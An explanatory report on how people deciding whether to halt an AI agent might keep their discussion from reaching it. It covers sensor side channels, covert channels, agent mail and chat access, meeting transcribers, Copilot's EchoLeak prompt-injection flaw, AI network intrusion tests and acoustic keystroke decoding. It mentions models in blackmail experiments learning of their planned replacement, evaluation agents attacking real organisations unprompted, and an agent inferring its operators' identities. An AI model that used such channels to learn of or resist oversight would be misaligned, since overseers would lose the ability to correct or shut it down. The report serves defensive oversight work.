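# Keeping human discussions of AI oversight confidential near AI-controlled sensors

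## What overseers might keep private, and how information leaks

The overseers of an AI system are the people with a say in changing, restricting or shutting it down. They may sometimes want to discuss such a step without the system learning what they say, but laptops, phones, cameras, conference microphones and the network could all carry their words to it. Armies have studied how equipment leaks secrets since the First World War, and computer scientists took up a related problem in the 1970s. How an AI would act on learning of a planned shutdown is a separate question, but *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a summary of a philosophy paper, gives one reason for caution: an AI with goals opposed to ours could use what it learns about control measures to defeat them.

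Suppose four people at a company meet to decide whether to halt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent has worked there for months, and its job requires it to read the office calendar and chat and to take notes through the equipment in the meeting rooms. Products with much of this access already exist. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google introduced an agent that works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365. It is so far available only in private preview for business customers.

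The four people's conversation is the obvious thing to protect. Their written plan may be more revealing, since it sets out what to switch off and when, and it can stay in a shared folder long after the conversation ends. Attendance can also reveal the subject, because anyone who sees the head of security, a company lawyer and the engineer in charge of the agent in one room can guess what they are discussing without hearing the conversation.

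Even the existence and time of a meeting can leak information. The SAIS Observer's *Side-Channel with Professor Ben Buchanan* gives the example of the "Pentagon Pizza Index", the idea that takeaway orders near the US defence headquarters surge during major events, often before the public knows about them. The index has not been formally tested, but the same reasoning applies wherever a routine is regular enough for a departure from it to stand out.

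Deciding whether to halt an AI system disrupts people's routines. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced procedures in August 2026 under which automated monitors alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), those teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. An observer who knew this rule and saw members of those teams drop their other appointments could infer that they were considering a pause, even without overhearing them.

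### Side channels and covert channels

The most direct leak is a microphone picking up a conversation. Security researchers sort less direct leaks by whether anyone has tampered with the equipment.

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a device or activity that reveals information about it. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists a program's running time, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an early case at a Bell laboratory during the Second World War. A researcher was testing a mixer, a machine that enciphered military teletype messages, and noticed that an oscilloscope at the far end of the laboratory showed a spike with every step the mixer took. The researcher could use those spikes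 to read the message that the machine was enciphering, even though the mixer was working as designed and nobody had tampered with it.

A covert channel is a hidden path used to deliberately send information out of a compromised device. NIST's *covert channel* entry refers to "two cooperating entities", a sender and a receiver. One example appears in a survey of brain-computer interface security by Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*. Software on a compromised computer varies the speed of the cooling fan so that the sound or vibration carries data. The fan's normally harmless noise becomes a covert channel once somebody has planted the software and something nearby is listening for the pattern.

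Unlike a covert channel, a side channel doesn't need a compromised device in the room. Even a perfect search for tampered devices would therefore close only the covert channels, because untampered equipment gives off signals too. After examining the Bell mixer, US government specialists tested other cipher machines, and every one radiated.

### Four conditions for a leak

For a private discussion to reach an AI, four things must hold together:

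1. A signal leaves the discussion. It may be sound, light, radio waves, network traffic or a change in somebody's routine.
2. A sensor picks the signal up.
3. The AI can read that sensor.
4. The AI can recover the meaning from the readings.

A defence works if it breaks any one of these conditions. The older official vocabulary covers three of them. NIST's entry for *compromising emanations* describes unintentional signals that would disclose information "if intercepted and analyzed". It leaves out the third condition, probably because a spy who plants an antenna can also read it. An AI with no sensors of its own depends on devices that other people installed, which overseers can often remove or disconnect.

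Wartime defences targeted different conditions. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the mixer's spikes outside a laboratory, so Bell engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text that the centre had been processing. Bell then proposed shielding, which contains radio waves and magnetic fields, and filtering, which stops signals from escaping along power and signal lines. Both target the first condition. Bell also proposed masking, which targets the fourth condition by burying the telltale signal among others.

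The Signal Corps rejected the shielded and filtered machine, which had trouble shedding heat and was hard to maintain. Instead, it told commanders to defend against the second condition by controlling a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. If 100 feet was really the diameter, the zone extended only 50 feet from the centre, and the Varick Street engineers had intercepted signals from 80 feet away. After the CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, new rules required stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or obtain a waiver. The NSA history describes the 200-foot limit as arbitrary. Officials chose it because it was the largest zone they thought most stations could maintain, and nobody had evidence that interception failed beyond it.

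Removing one of the conditions for a leak blocks only one path. A heavy door may keep a microphone in the corridor from picking up speech, but a phone in someone's pocket could still record the discussion, and a calendar entry could still reveal that it took place.

A recording can also leak information long after it was made. Bagley and colleagues warn of adversaries who store recordings that nobody can yet interpret and wait for better decoding software. As evidence that old data can become informative, they cite a study that decoded more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scans other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. Overseers who keep a muffled recording of a meeting therefore run the risk, for as long as the file exists, that new software will make it intelligible.

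### Granted access, intrusion and no access

The third condition, whether the AI can read the sensor, has three possible answers.

An organisation may have chosen to give an AI access to its meeting rooms. Microsoft's AI agent Facilitator listens to in-person meetings in rooms with Teams equipment and writes notes. Somebody in the room must start it by scanning a code with a phone. The room display then shows that the agent is listening, and participants can mute the microphone or remove the agent from the meeting. *AI-powered notes for in-person meetings* (Microsoft, 2026) listed the feature as rolling out in October 2026 and said that no data stays in the room. The controls are useful if the software behind them works as described and nobody has altered it. A smaller leak remains, because a presence detector wakes the room's display before anyone invites the agent, so the equipment registers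 that people have arrived even if they want no notes. Whether an AI can see that reading depends on how the organisation has set up its systems.

An AI may instead gain access by breaking in. In August 2026 TechSpot reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets. OpenAI said in the same month that its Astra models may have a "critical" level of cyber capability. Neither account concerns microphones or cameras, but a networked camera is a computer, and a model that can break into well-defended companies might well be able to break into an office camera. Overseers of such a model have reason to plan as if it could gain access to any networked sensor near them.

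In the third case, the AI has no access. A cassette recorder could capture every word of the meeting, and the AI would learn nothing unless somebody later uploaded the recording. This is the most reassuring of the three cases but the hardest to verify, because an intrusion would turn it into the second case without any visible change in the room.

### Signal, noise and decibels

Whether a sensor picks up something useful depends on how strong the wanted signal is compared with everything else it records. Engineers call this the signal-to-noise ratio and usually give it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure. A power ratio *R* equals 10 × log₁₀(*R*) decibels, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB roughly a factor of two. Decibels are convenient because engineers can add successive losses instead of multiplying ratios.

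Ordinary office walls can block most of a signal's power and still leave enough for an eavesdropper to use. Kuhn (2002), in *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers*, describes picking up the image on a flat-panel display by radio from two offices away, through three plasterboard walls that each weakened the signal by 2.7 dB. Together the walls weakened it by 8.1 dB, a factor of about 6.5, so roughly 15% of the power got through. If the signal would have been 20 dB above the noise without the walls, or a hundred times as strong, and the noise at the receiver stayed the same, the signal would still be 11.9 dB above the noise with the walls, or about 15 times as strong.

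Repetition can make up for such losses. A screen redraws the same page many times a second, and averaging the copies makes the image stand out from random noise. When Kuhn averaged 256 copies of a page of test text, character-recognition software read it almost without error. With 16 copies, it read "The quick brown fox" as "Ihc quick bcown fox". If the noise varies randomly between copies, averaging sixteen times as many improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 12 dB, which is more than the three walls reduced it. People in a meeting usually say a sentence only once, so a listener has much less to average.

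### Keeping a secret and proving an order

A message is confidential if only the intended recipients learn what it says, and authentic if it came from the person named as its sender. Overseers need both, often at different times, and protecting one does little to protect the other.

If the four people agree to halt the agent, somebody has to send an order to the operators, and by then secrecy may no longer matter much. But the operators must be able to tell a genuine order from a forged one. Even if a soundproof room kept the agent from overhearing the meeting, an agent with permission to write email and chat messages could, in principle, send a note in an overseer's name calling the alarm false.

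The usual remedy is a cryptographic signature. Bagley and colleagues recommend it for firmware, the low-level software inside a device. A verified party signs each update, and the device rejects any update without a valid signature. Similarly, an overseer can sign a halt order with a private key, and the receiving system can check the signature. Anyone who intercepts the signed order can still read it, so the planning beforehand needs a different kind of protection.

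### Two older lines of research

Military work on stray signals came first, and Kuhn traces it to 1914, when the German army began using valve amplifiers to listen to distant British, French and Russian field telephones through the currents they sent into the ground. TEMPEST was originally the NSA's cover name for compromising emissions from equipment, and now also refers to measures that protect against them. Much of the work stayed secret. Kuhn noted in 2002 that the US laboratory test standards were still classified, 17 years after Wim van Eck had shown television viewers that a modified TV set could pick up what was on a video display.

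*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program may do its job correctly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. The note lists ways a program can leak data, from leaving a file where the owner can find it to encoding data in the bill. In the subtlest, the program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program reads the message from the changes in performance. Lampson called such paths covert channels, meaning channels "not intended for information transfer at all", and pointed out that with suitable coding, any nonzero effect, however small, could carry a message reliably.

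Lampson's strictest rule forbade a confined program to call any other program, which he dismissed as "quite impractical". A less strict alternative was to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that such a cap offers little protection when the parties can reason about what to send, since they can use even a tiny capacity to send the most damaging fact. For overseers, that fact may be the yes-or-no answer to whether they are going to halt the AI.

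Lampson's problem only partly matches oversight, because his untrusted program already holds the secret and must not send it, whereas overseers hold the secret themselves and the AI might overhear it. But he also observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer from a program, generally leaves no evidence, and this applies to oversight too. Overseers who see no sign that an AI has overheard them therefore have little evidence that it hasn't.

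In most published eavesdropping experiments, human researchers chose the target, placed the sensor and adjusted the analysis until it worked, as the Bell engineers did on Varick Street. Applying their results to an AI is an inference that could overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do. An AI confined to the sensors already in an office cannot carry an antenna to a better spot, but it may have access to many sensors at once, and the analysis is becoming easier to automate. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, concludes that they lower the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, still call the field "largely manual", but their partly automated system could tell which of 100 apps was open on an iPhone with 98.1% accuracy. That test used readings that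 the phone's software makes available to ordinary apps, not radio emissions or other physical signals, so it is weak evidence about what an AI could learn from a conversation across a room.

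## Ordinary access: AI in email, chat, meetings and connected devices

An AI system often doesn't need stray signals, because the people it works for have given it their messages. All four conditions for a leak then hold, and a language model can understand plain text without the reconstruction that a muffled recording needs.

Overseers are likely to meet this kind of access in four forms. The table gives the usual arrangement for each.

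| Route | What the AI receives | Who grants the access | What remains afterwards | How to withdraw the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with mail and chat permissions | Messages, attachments, calendar entries and the names on them | The account holder, or an administrator for everyone | Logs on the provider's servers and any notes the agent saved | Revoke the permission, then delete the logs separately |
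| Meeting transcriber | Speech, speakers' names and times | Whoever starts it, often a single participant | A recording, transcript or summary, sometimes with copies in several inboxes | Remove it from the meeting, then find and delete each copy |
| Assistant that indexes documents | Any file or email its user can open | Usually an administrator | An index, and earlier answers that drew on the file | Exclude the file by a label and policy, or store it elsewhere |
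| Published plan in training data | The text as published | Whoever published it, and the developer who collected it | Traces in the model's parameters | No reliable way for a trained model; developers can filter the next one's data |

### Agents with mail and chat permissions

An agent that answers email has to read email, and its permission often covers a whole account. *Artificial Insecurity*, by the digital rights group Access Now, quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messenger, on the "root permission problem" that arises when people give agents total access to their systems and data. An agent with such access will come across a message about its own future while doing its job, without having to look for it. In Anthropic's simulated blackmail experiments, models learned this way that a company planned to replace them.

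Revoking the permission stops the agent from reading anything new but doesn't erase what it has already read. According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), providers of AI assistants may keep logs of users' inputs and the assistant's answers, along with the time, device type and region. Providers commonly collect this data by default, users can't always see it, and one of its uses is to train the model further. A remark about halting an agent could therefore end up in the training data for that agent's successor.

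Logs can also reach outsiders. Access Now recounts that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, containing users' chat histories and secret keys. In another case, browser extensions advertised as offering "AI protection" were collecting the prompts and answers of eight million people. An AI with web access could have read the open database as easily as a person could, though neither case involved an AI reading the data.

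One careful overseer cannot keep a group chat confidential if another member shares it with an AI. Meta added its AI chatbot to WhatsApp in April 2024, and according to Access Now, any participant in a chat can ask it to summarise the conversation. The text then passes through Meta's servers, whether or not the other participants agree. The "advanced chat privacy" setting prevents this, but users must turn it on separately for each chat. Splunk's *When AI Joins the Chat* raises the same concern about workplace group chats, where one person's assistant may expose everyone's messages.

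Narrower permissions help, but an agent can still learn a good deal about the people around it from scraps of information. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research, none of which it had been given. An agent with access to overseers' calendars, file names and task lists may similarly be able to infer their plan, even if they hide the plan itself.

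### Meeting transcribers

A transcriber turns speech, which normally leaves no record, into a searchable document. The room display clearly shows that Microsoft's Facilitator is present. Some other transcribers join an online meeting as an extra attendee because a participant has linked the service to a calendar. Others run on a participant's computer and never appear in the attendee list.

Two disputes over the transcription service Otter show what can go wrong. In September 2024 Alex Bilzerian, an engineer, reported receiving an automatic email from Otter after a video call with investors who had used it to record the call. The email contained a transcript that included hours of the investors' private conversation after the call. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Otter recorded people who had no account with it and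 had not agreed to be recorded, and that it used their conversations to train its speech recognition.

The first dispute is more instructive for overseers. As far as anyone has reported, the software worked normally and the investors forgot it was still running. People often speak most frankly after the formal meeting ends. The automatic email also shows why deletion is hard, because a copy was in someone else's inbox before anyone noticed the mistake.

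### Assistants that search the organisation's documents

An assistant that indexes documents may have read the overseers' written halt plan before they meet. Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the most widely used assistants, works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it draws on the files and messages its user can open. Its limits have failed in two documented cases.

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could extract internal emails, spreadsheets and chats by emailing a Copilot user, who did not have to click on anything. The attacker also didn't need to log in to the victim's systems, according to Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*. Splunk notes that the flaw scored 9.3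 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak in Copilot. Its first attempt in April 2025 fell short, and it found further problems in May. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a weakness rather than a theft. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks such flaws, counted it as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss traced it to a design that lets agents process trusted instructions and untrusted text together, and he expected a lasting fix to require redesigning the agents.

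The EchoLeak flaw let an outsider make Copilot pass on files it could already read. Overseers therefore have to think about every AI that can open their documents, including ones they don't plan to shut down. A harmless assistant with access to the halt plan could leak it to anyone who exploits a similar flaw.

The second failure involved no attacker. Organisations can mark an email or document as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps marked items away from Copilot. On 21 January 2026 customers began reporting that Copilot's chat feature was summarising such emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* explains that inboxes were unaffected, but the assistant was reading the Sent and Drafts folders, presumably along with incoming messages quoted in those threads. A BBC story reprinted by Ada Derana adds that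 a notice on a support dashboard for health service staff in England attributed the bug to a "code issue". Microsoft has since issued a fix.

Such a failure is especially bad in a Drafts folder. If an overseer writes a shutdown order on Monday and waits until Thursday for a colleague's approval, the order sits there for three days without any other human having seen it.

DIGIT quotes Microsoft's defence that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". That may be a fair answer to customers worried about colleagues reading their mail, but Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* points out that such labels exist specifically to prevent automated access. If the aim is to keep the AI itself from reading an email, it makes no difference that the summary went only to the email's author.

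Even when a confidentiality label works, the assistant may reveal that the labelled material exists. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test with the policy in place. The tester sent a message marked confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot withheld the content but replied that it had found a sensitive internal email on the subject. If the project had been named "Agent shutdown", that answer would have given away most of the secret. Moving a file to a place the assistant cannot search is safer than labelling it, because a label works only if the assistant's own software recognises and respects it.

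### Published plans and training data

Knodel and colleagues note that developers have already trained language models on the text that is publicly accessible online. A shutdown procedure on a company's website, or a news story about one, is likely to be included the next time developers collect training data. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a training run has been in the press since August 2026, so any model trained on later web text may have learned it.

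Publication is the hardest of the four routes to reverse. Training on a published plan changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and leaves no file of the plan in the model to delete. Isolating the model from the internet afterwards doesn't remove what it has learned. A developer can filter the data for the next model. AISI reported in October 2026 that such filtering was effective in models of proteins, but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A plan could well be harder to filter out than protein data, because journalists, bloggers and forum users will have described it in their own words.

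This route's great advantage over the others is that the overseers choose what to publish. They can announce that a halt procedure exists without naming the people who carry it out. That choice protects them only as long as private text stays out of training data, and Knodel and colleagues see pressure to include it. Good public text is running short, and companies have been quietly changing their terms of service to train on more of their users' data.

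### Why end-to-end encryption does not help

The four people in the office might respond by moving their discussion to a messenger with end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message, the messaging company's servers pass on the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it with a secret key that never leaves the phone. Knodel and colleagues state the formal guarantee that someone who has only the scrambled message and its length can't guess anything about the content noticeably better than at random. An AI that reads the messaging company's servers or the network in between would therefore not learn even the first letter.

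The guarantee covers a message only while it travels between the phones, which are the two "ends". Both phones must display the message in readable form, so software on either one may be able to read it. Knodel and colleagues say that no technical measure could let people read their own messages and also stop them from showing those messages to others. They compare this to a letter, which the friend who receives it can pass on however secretly it was delivered. But a company can also set up a phone to forward readable copies automatically, and an ordinary user would find that very hard to notice.

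Engineers have two ways to limit the damage when an AI feature processes private messages, but neither is well suited to keeping overseers' discussions from the AI they oversee. One is to run the model on the phone itself, so that the text never leaves it. This works if the model is a small, unrelated one, but not if it is the system under discussion or shares its notes with that system. The other is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip where a program can run without the computer's owner seeing its data. Knodel and colleagues describe it as a lockbox. It can hide a conversation from the company that runs the server, but not from an AI running inside it.

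Encryption is still worth having because it keeps out any AI that can reach only the servers or the network. To keep out an AI that runs on phones, every overseer needs a phone without it.

### Access by intrusion

An AI may still be able to break into an organisation's systems after the organisation has withdrawn every permission it granted. The strongest recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI modelled on a company with good defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

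AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Progress has been quick. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

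Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team probably matters most for an office, because a 15-hour intrusion gives alert defenders time to notice it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public version. But those safeguards exist mainly to stop people from misusing the model, and it is unclear how well they would restrain a model acting on its own initiative.

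Results on real products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, covers challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", though few offices are likely to be among the best-defended targets.

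In these tests people told the models to attack, but models have also attacked without being told to. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". This is evidence that a model may break in without orders, but it doesn't show that a model would look for its overseers' messages. A model that controlled a company's network could probably read the company's mail and files, so intrusion is a second way to obtain everything in the first three rows of the table.

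Intrusion can also reach microphones and cameras, including those in devices that people may not think of as sensors. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to write a program for steering a new DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that a fault in DJI's systems caused the company's servers to treat Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. TechSpot puts the number at about 6,700, or more than 10,000 devices including the portable power stations that used the same servers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the vacuums exposed live video, sound from their microphones, detailed floor plans and their locations.

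Azdoufal was not trying to break in and, according to Tom's Hardware, told The Verge that no bypassing or cracking was involved. The AI was writing code for a person with a harmless aim, not acting on its own. The case is relevant because the fault was on the manufacturer's servers, so an owner with a strong password and a well-run home network was as exposed as anyone else and had no way of knowing. DJI has issued several patches, though Barrientos reports in *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* that some gaps remained. An overseer cannot check a manufacturer's servers, but can carry the vacuum cleaner out of the room or disconnect it.

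### Ordinary access ranked against side channels

On this evidence, the access that people have granted to AI should rank first among sources of leaks, followed by intrusion into accounts and files, intrusion into networked microphones and cameras, and finally physical side channels. Published plans don't fit this ranking because they will almost certainly reach an AI but contain only what the overseers decided to release.

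The order reflects how much still has to go right for the AI. If it has been granted access, nothing more has to go right. The Copilot bug was a coding error that exposed confidential drafts without anyone's skill or intent. An intruder has to break in first but then finds the same clean text, and the Zero Energy runs suggest that breaking in may cost a few hundred dollars where nobody is watching. A hacked microphone is somewhat less useful than a hacked mailbox because it has to be in the right room at the right time. A side channel requires a suitable sensor within range, a signal that stands out from the noise, and a way to turn the result back into words. The Bell engineers and Kuhn met all those requirements, but with equipment and positions they chose themselves.

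Side-channel attacks may be underreported compared with software bugs. Companies publish notices about bugs, and researchers win recognition for finding them, but a successful side-channel attack may leave nothing to report. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. However, the difficulty of carrying them out also suggests they are rare, and that argument doesn't depend on counting cases.

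The ranking applies to an ordinary office and changes as overseers act on it. If a group moves its plan to paper, leaves its phones outside and meets in a room without networked equipment, it closes the first three routes, and any remaining risk comes from side channels. Few groups start with these precautions in place. The four people deciding whether to halt their office agent would gain more from taking the plan out of the shared folder than from shielding the meeting room.

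## Sound: keystrokes, speech and the vibrations they cause

Suppose the four people take their halt plan out of the shared folder, and one of them retypes it on a laptop with no network connection. The agent can no longer open the file, but it still takes notes through the meeting-room microphone, which can also pick up the keystrokes. Researchers have shown for more than twenty years that a recording of typing can reveal the text. The microphone would pick up speech far more easily, so overheard typing matters mainly when people write what they have decided not to say aloud.

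### From a key press to readable text

An eavesdropper needs four stages to turn the sound of typing into text, and each can fail.

A keystroke makes a sound because the finger's blow shakes the switch, the keycap and the laptop's case. Each key sits at a different point on the case and so makes a slightly different click, though neighbouring keys sound alike because their vibrations travel through the same parts of the case. Typing style also affects how many keystrokes can be recognised. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) reviews an earlier experiment in which touch typing reduced recognition from 64% of keystrokes to 40%.

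Next, a microphone records the clicks, and software cuts the recording into single keystrokes. Background noise can drown out the clicks, meeting software can filter them out, and very fast typing makes them overlap. Cutting in the wrong place also reduces accuracy. When Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, shifted each keystroke's start at random by up to 30 milliseconds, the share of keys they read correctly fell from 81% to 70%.

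A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then predicts which key made each sound. Many classifiers work on a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is over time, so they can use image-recognition methods. Classifiers do much worse on keyboards that were not in their training data.

Finally, a language model corrects the guesses, much as autocorrect turns "attwnded" into "attended". It can't help with text in which every character is equally likely, and it has little context to use when most letters are wrong.

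### One laptop, then thirty-seven keyboards

Spies were using such sounds by the 1950s, when British agents listened to the cipher machines in an Egyptian embassy, as Harrison and colleagues recount. Researchers most often cite *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* by Asonov and Agrawal (2004) as the first attack on a keyboard. They worked mainly with the bulky plastic keyboards of the time, but had some success with a cash-machine keypad, a corded telephone and two keys of a laptop. Two later teams could not reproduce their results with neural networks, and for years other kinds of classifier did better.

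Harrison and colleagues used neural networks again. They pressed each of 36 letter and number keys on one MacBook Pro 25 times, trained a classifier on most of the 900 recordings and tested it on 180 others. It identified 95% of the keystrokes recorded by a phone 17 centimetres away and 93% of those recorded through the video-calling program Zoom. Random guessing would have got about 3%. The mistakes were informative too, since five of the nine on the phone recordings were only one key away from the right answer.

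These conditions were easy because the classifier was trained on the same laptop it was attacking, and its input was keys pressed repeatedly rather than running text. In the Zoom test, the laptop was alone in the meeting and made the recording itself, so the sound never crossed the internet. During development, the Zoom result also depended heavily on how the researchers divided the recordings into training and validation sets. The best validation accuracy was 96% with one split and no higher than 52% with another.

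Even at 95% accuracy per key, a classifier will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long string. If it reads each key correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it has a *pⁿ* chance of reading *n* characters without a mistake. For 20 characters, that is about 36% at 95% accuracy (0.95²⁰) and about 23% at the Zoom figure of 93%. At 95% accuracy, a 20-character string contains one wrong character on average, which makes a password useless but barely affects a sentence.

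Maurya and colleagues tested whether these attacks would work on a keyboard that the eavesdropper had not recorded beforehand, using typing from 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards. Four standard classifiers scored between 88% and 95% on keyboards from their training data, but only 48% to 58% on others. The resonance of a laptop's case affects the sound of every keystroke, so the classifiers had learned to recognise the keyboard as much as the keys.

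DECKER, the system that Maurya and colleagues built in response, filters out much of that colouring. It also trains the classifier to represent each click by features that identify the key but not the keyboard. DECKER identified 98.9% of keystrokes on familiar keyboards and 81.3% on unfamiliar ones. By the formula above, an attacker with 81.3% accuracy would recover a 20-character string perfectly less than 2% of the time, so an unfamiliar keyboard still protects a password fairly well if the attacker has only the sound.

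Other changes also reduce accuracy. In *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a master's thesis that extends the work, Maurya (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 98.1% to 78.9% in surroundings missing from the training data. It fell to 74.6% when the recording device changed. But in the new surroundings, the right key was still among the classifier's top five predictions 94.1% of the time, which is often enough for a language model to pick it out.

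### Why prose is easier to recover than a random password

Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, tested how well language models can correct errors in text recovered from keystroke sounds. They added artificial noise to Harrison and colleagues' recordings and joined the key presses into 1,000 English sentences. They then asked several language models to correct the classifier's output. They scored the results with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

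When about 85% of the characters recovered from the phone recordings were correct, the uncorrected text scored 0.08, because almost every phrase contained a mistake. Correcting it with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the score to 0.92. When about 70% of the characters were correct, GPT-4o raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64. A model that Ayati and colleagues estimated to be 67 times smaller did almost as well after they trained it for the task.

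However, nobody had typed these sentences. The recordings didn't include the sound of a space bar, so the researchers assumed that a classifier would recognise spaces as accurately as letters. The noise was a computer-generated hiss. But GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably correct more errors.

Maurya and colleagues found a similar effect with real typists on unfamiliar keyboards. GPT-4 raised the share of sentences that DECKER recovered perfectly from 42.6% to 72.8%. The 42.6% is surprisingly high, because if 18.7% of characters were wrong and the errors were independent, only about one 40-character sentence in 4,000 would be free of them. Either the errors were concentrated in some sentences, or the 18.7% and 42.6% describe different samples. The worked example above therefore shows how errors add up, but it may not predict the result for a particular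 recording well.

Prose is vulnerable because it is predictable. If the classifier reads "halt the agemt on Thirsday", the surrounding letters and words show what the typist meant. In a random password, an "m" is as likely as an "n", and the surrounding characters give no clue to which was typed. Maurya and colleagues found that a language model raised the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points when the passwords followed common human habits, but by no more than 2 to 3 points when they were random. Ayati and colleagues warn that passphrases made of ordinary words can be corrected in the same way.

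The accuracy an eavesdropper needs also depends on the goal. A stolen password has to be exactly right, but a reader can still work out what is going to happen from a halt plan with a tenth of its letters wrong. Even random passwords aren't safe, since a classifier that reads 95% of keys correctly would recover more than a third of 20-character passwords in full without a language model.

### Reading a keyboard without labelled recordings

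The classifiers described so far all learned from recordings labelled with the key that made each sound. Harrison and colleagues needed labelled recordings from the target laptop, and Maurya and colleagues needed them from many other keyboards. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used no labelled recordings in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, a study led from Tohoku University in Japan.

Their approach resembles breaking a simple cipher. Software sorts the keystrokes into groups that sound alike, without identifying which letter any group stands for. A language model then works out which letters would turn the sequence into English. Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar tried this idea in 2005 with simpler statistics. The newer system keeps several candidate letters for each group while it examines the text on both sides of each keystroke. It then uses the words it rates most likely to be correct to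 revise its estimate of which letters each group stands for, and repeats the process.

Okada and colleagues tested it on four laptops, using a phone beside the keyboard to record the typing of three business-style emails of about 430 characters each. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. From the first 150 keystrokes, or about 30 words, the average score was 0.941, which corresponds to a character error rate of about 6% (six mistakes per 100 characters of the original). Two older decoding methods scored 0.397 and 0.311 on the same recordings, even when a modern language model corrected their output.

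With only 100 keystrokes, the new system scored 0.442, and its output was mostly unreadable. A single short line therefore has too few keystrokes for the system, while a one-page plan has far more than it needs.

The researchers also tried three harder situations. In the first, a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations in solid objects, sat 3 metres from the laptop on the same desk. In the second, the microphone was on the other side of a wall. In the third, the eavesdropper was another participant in a call on Google Meet, Microsoft Teams or Zoom. Scores generally reached about 0.9 within 150 to 250 keystrokes.

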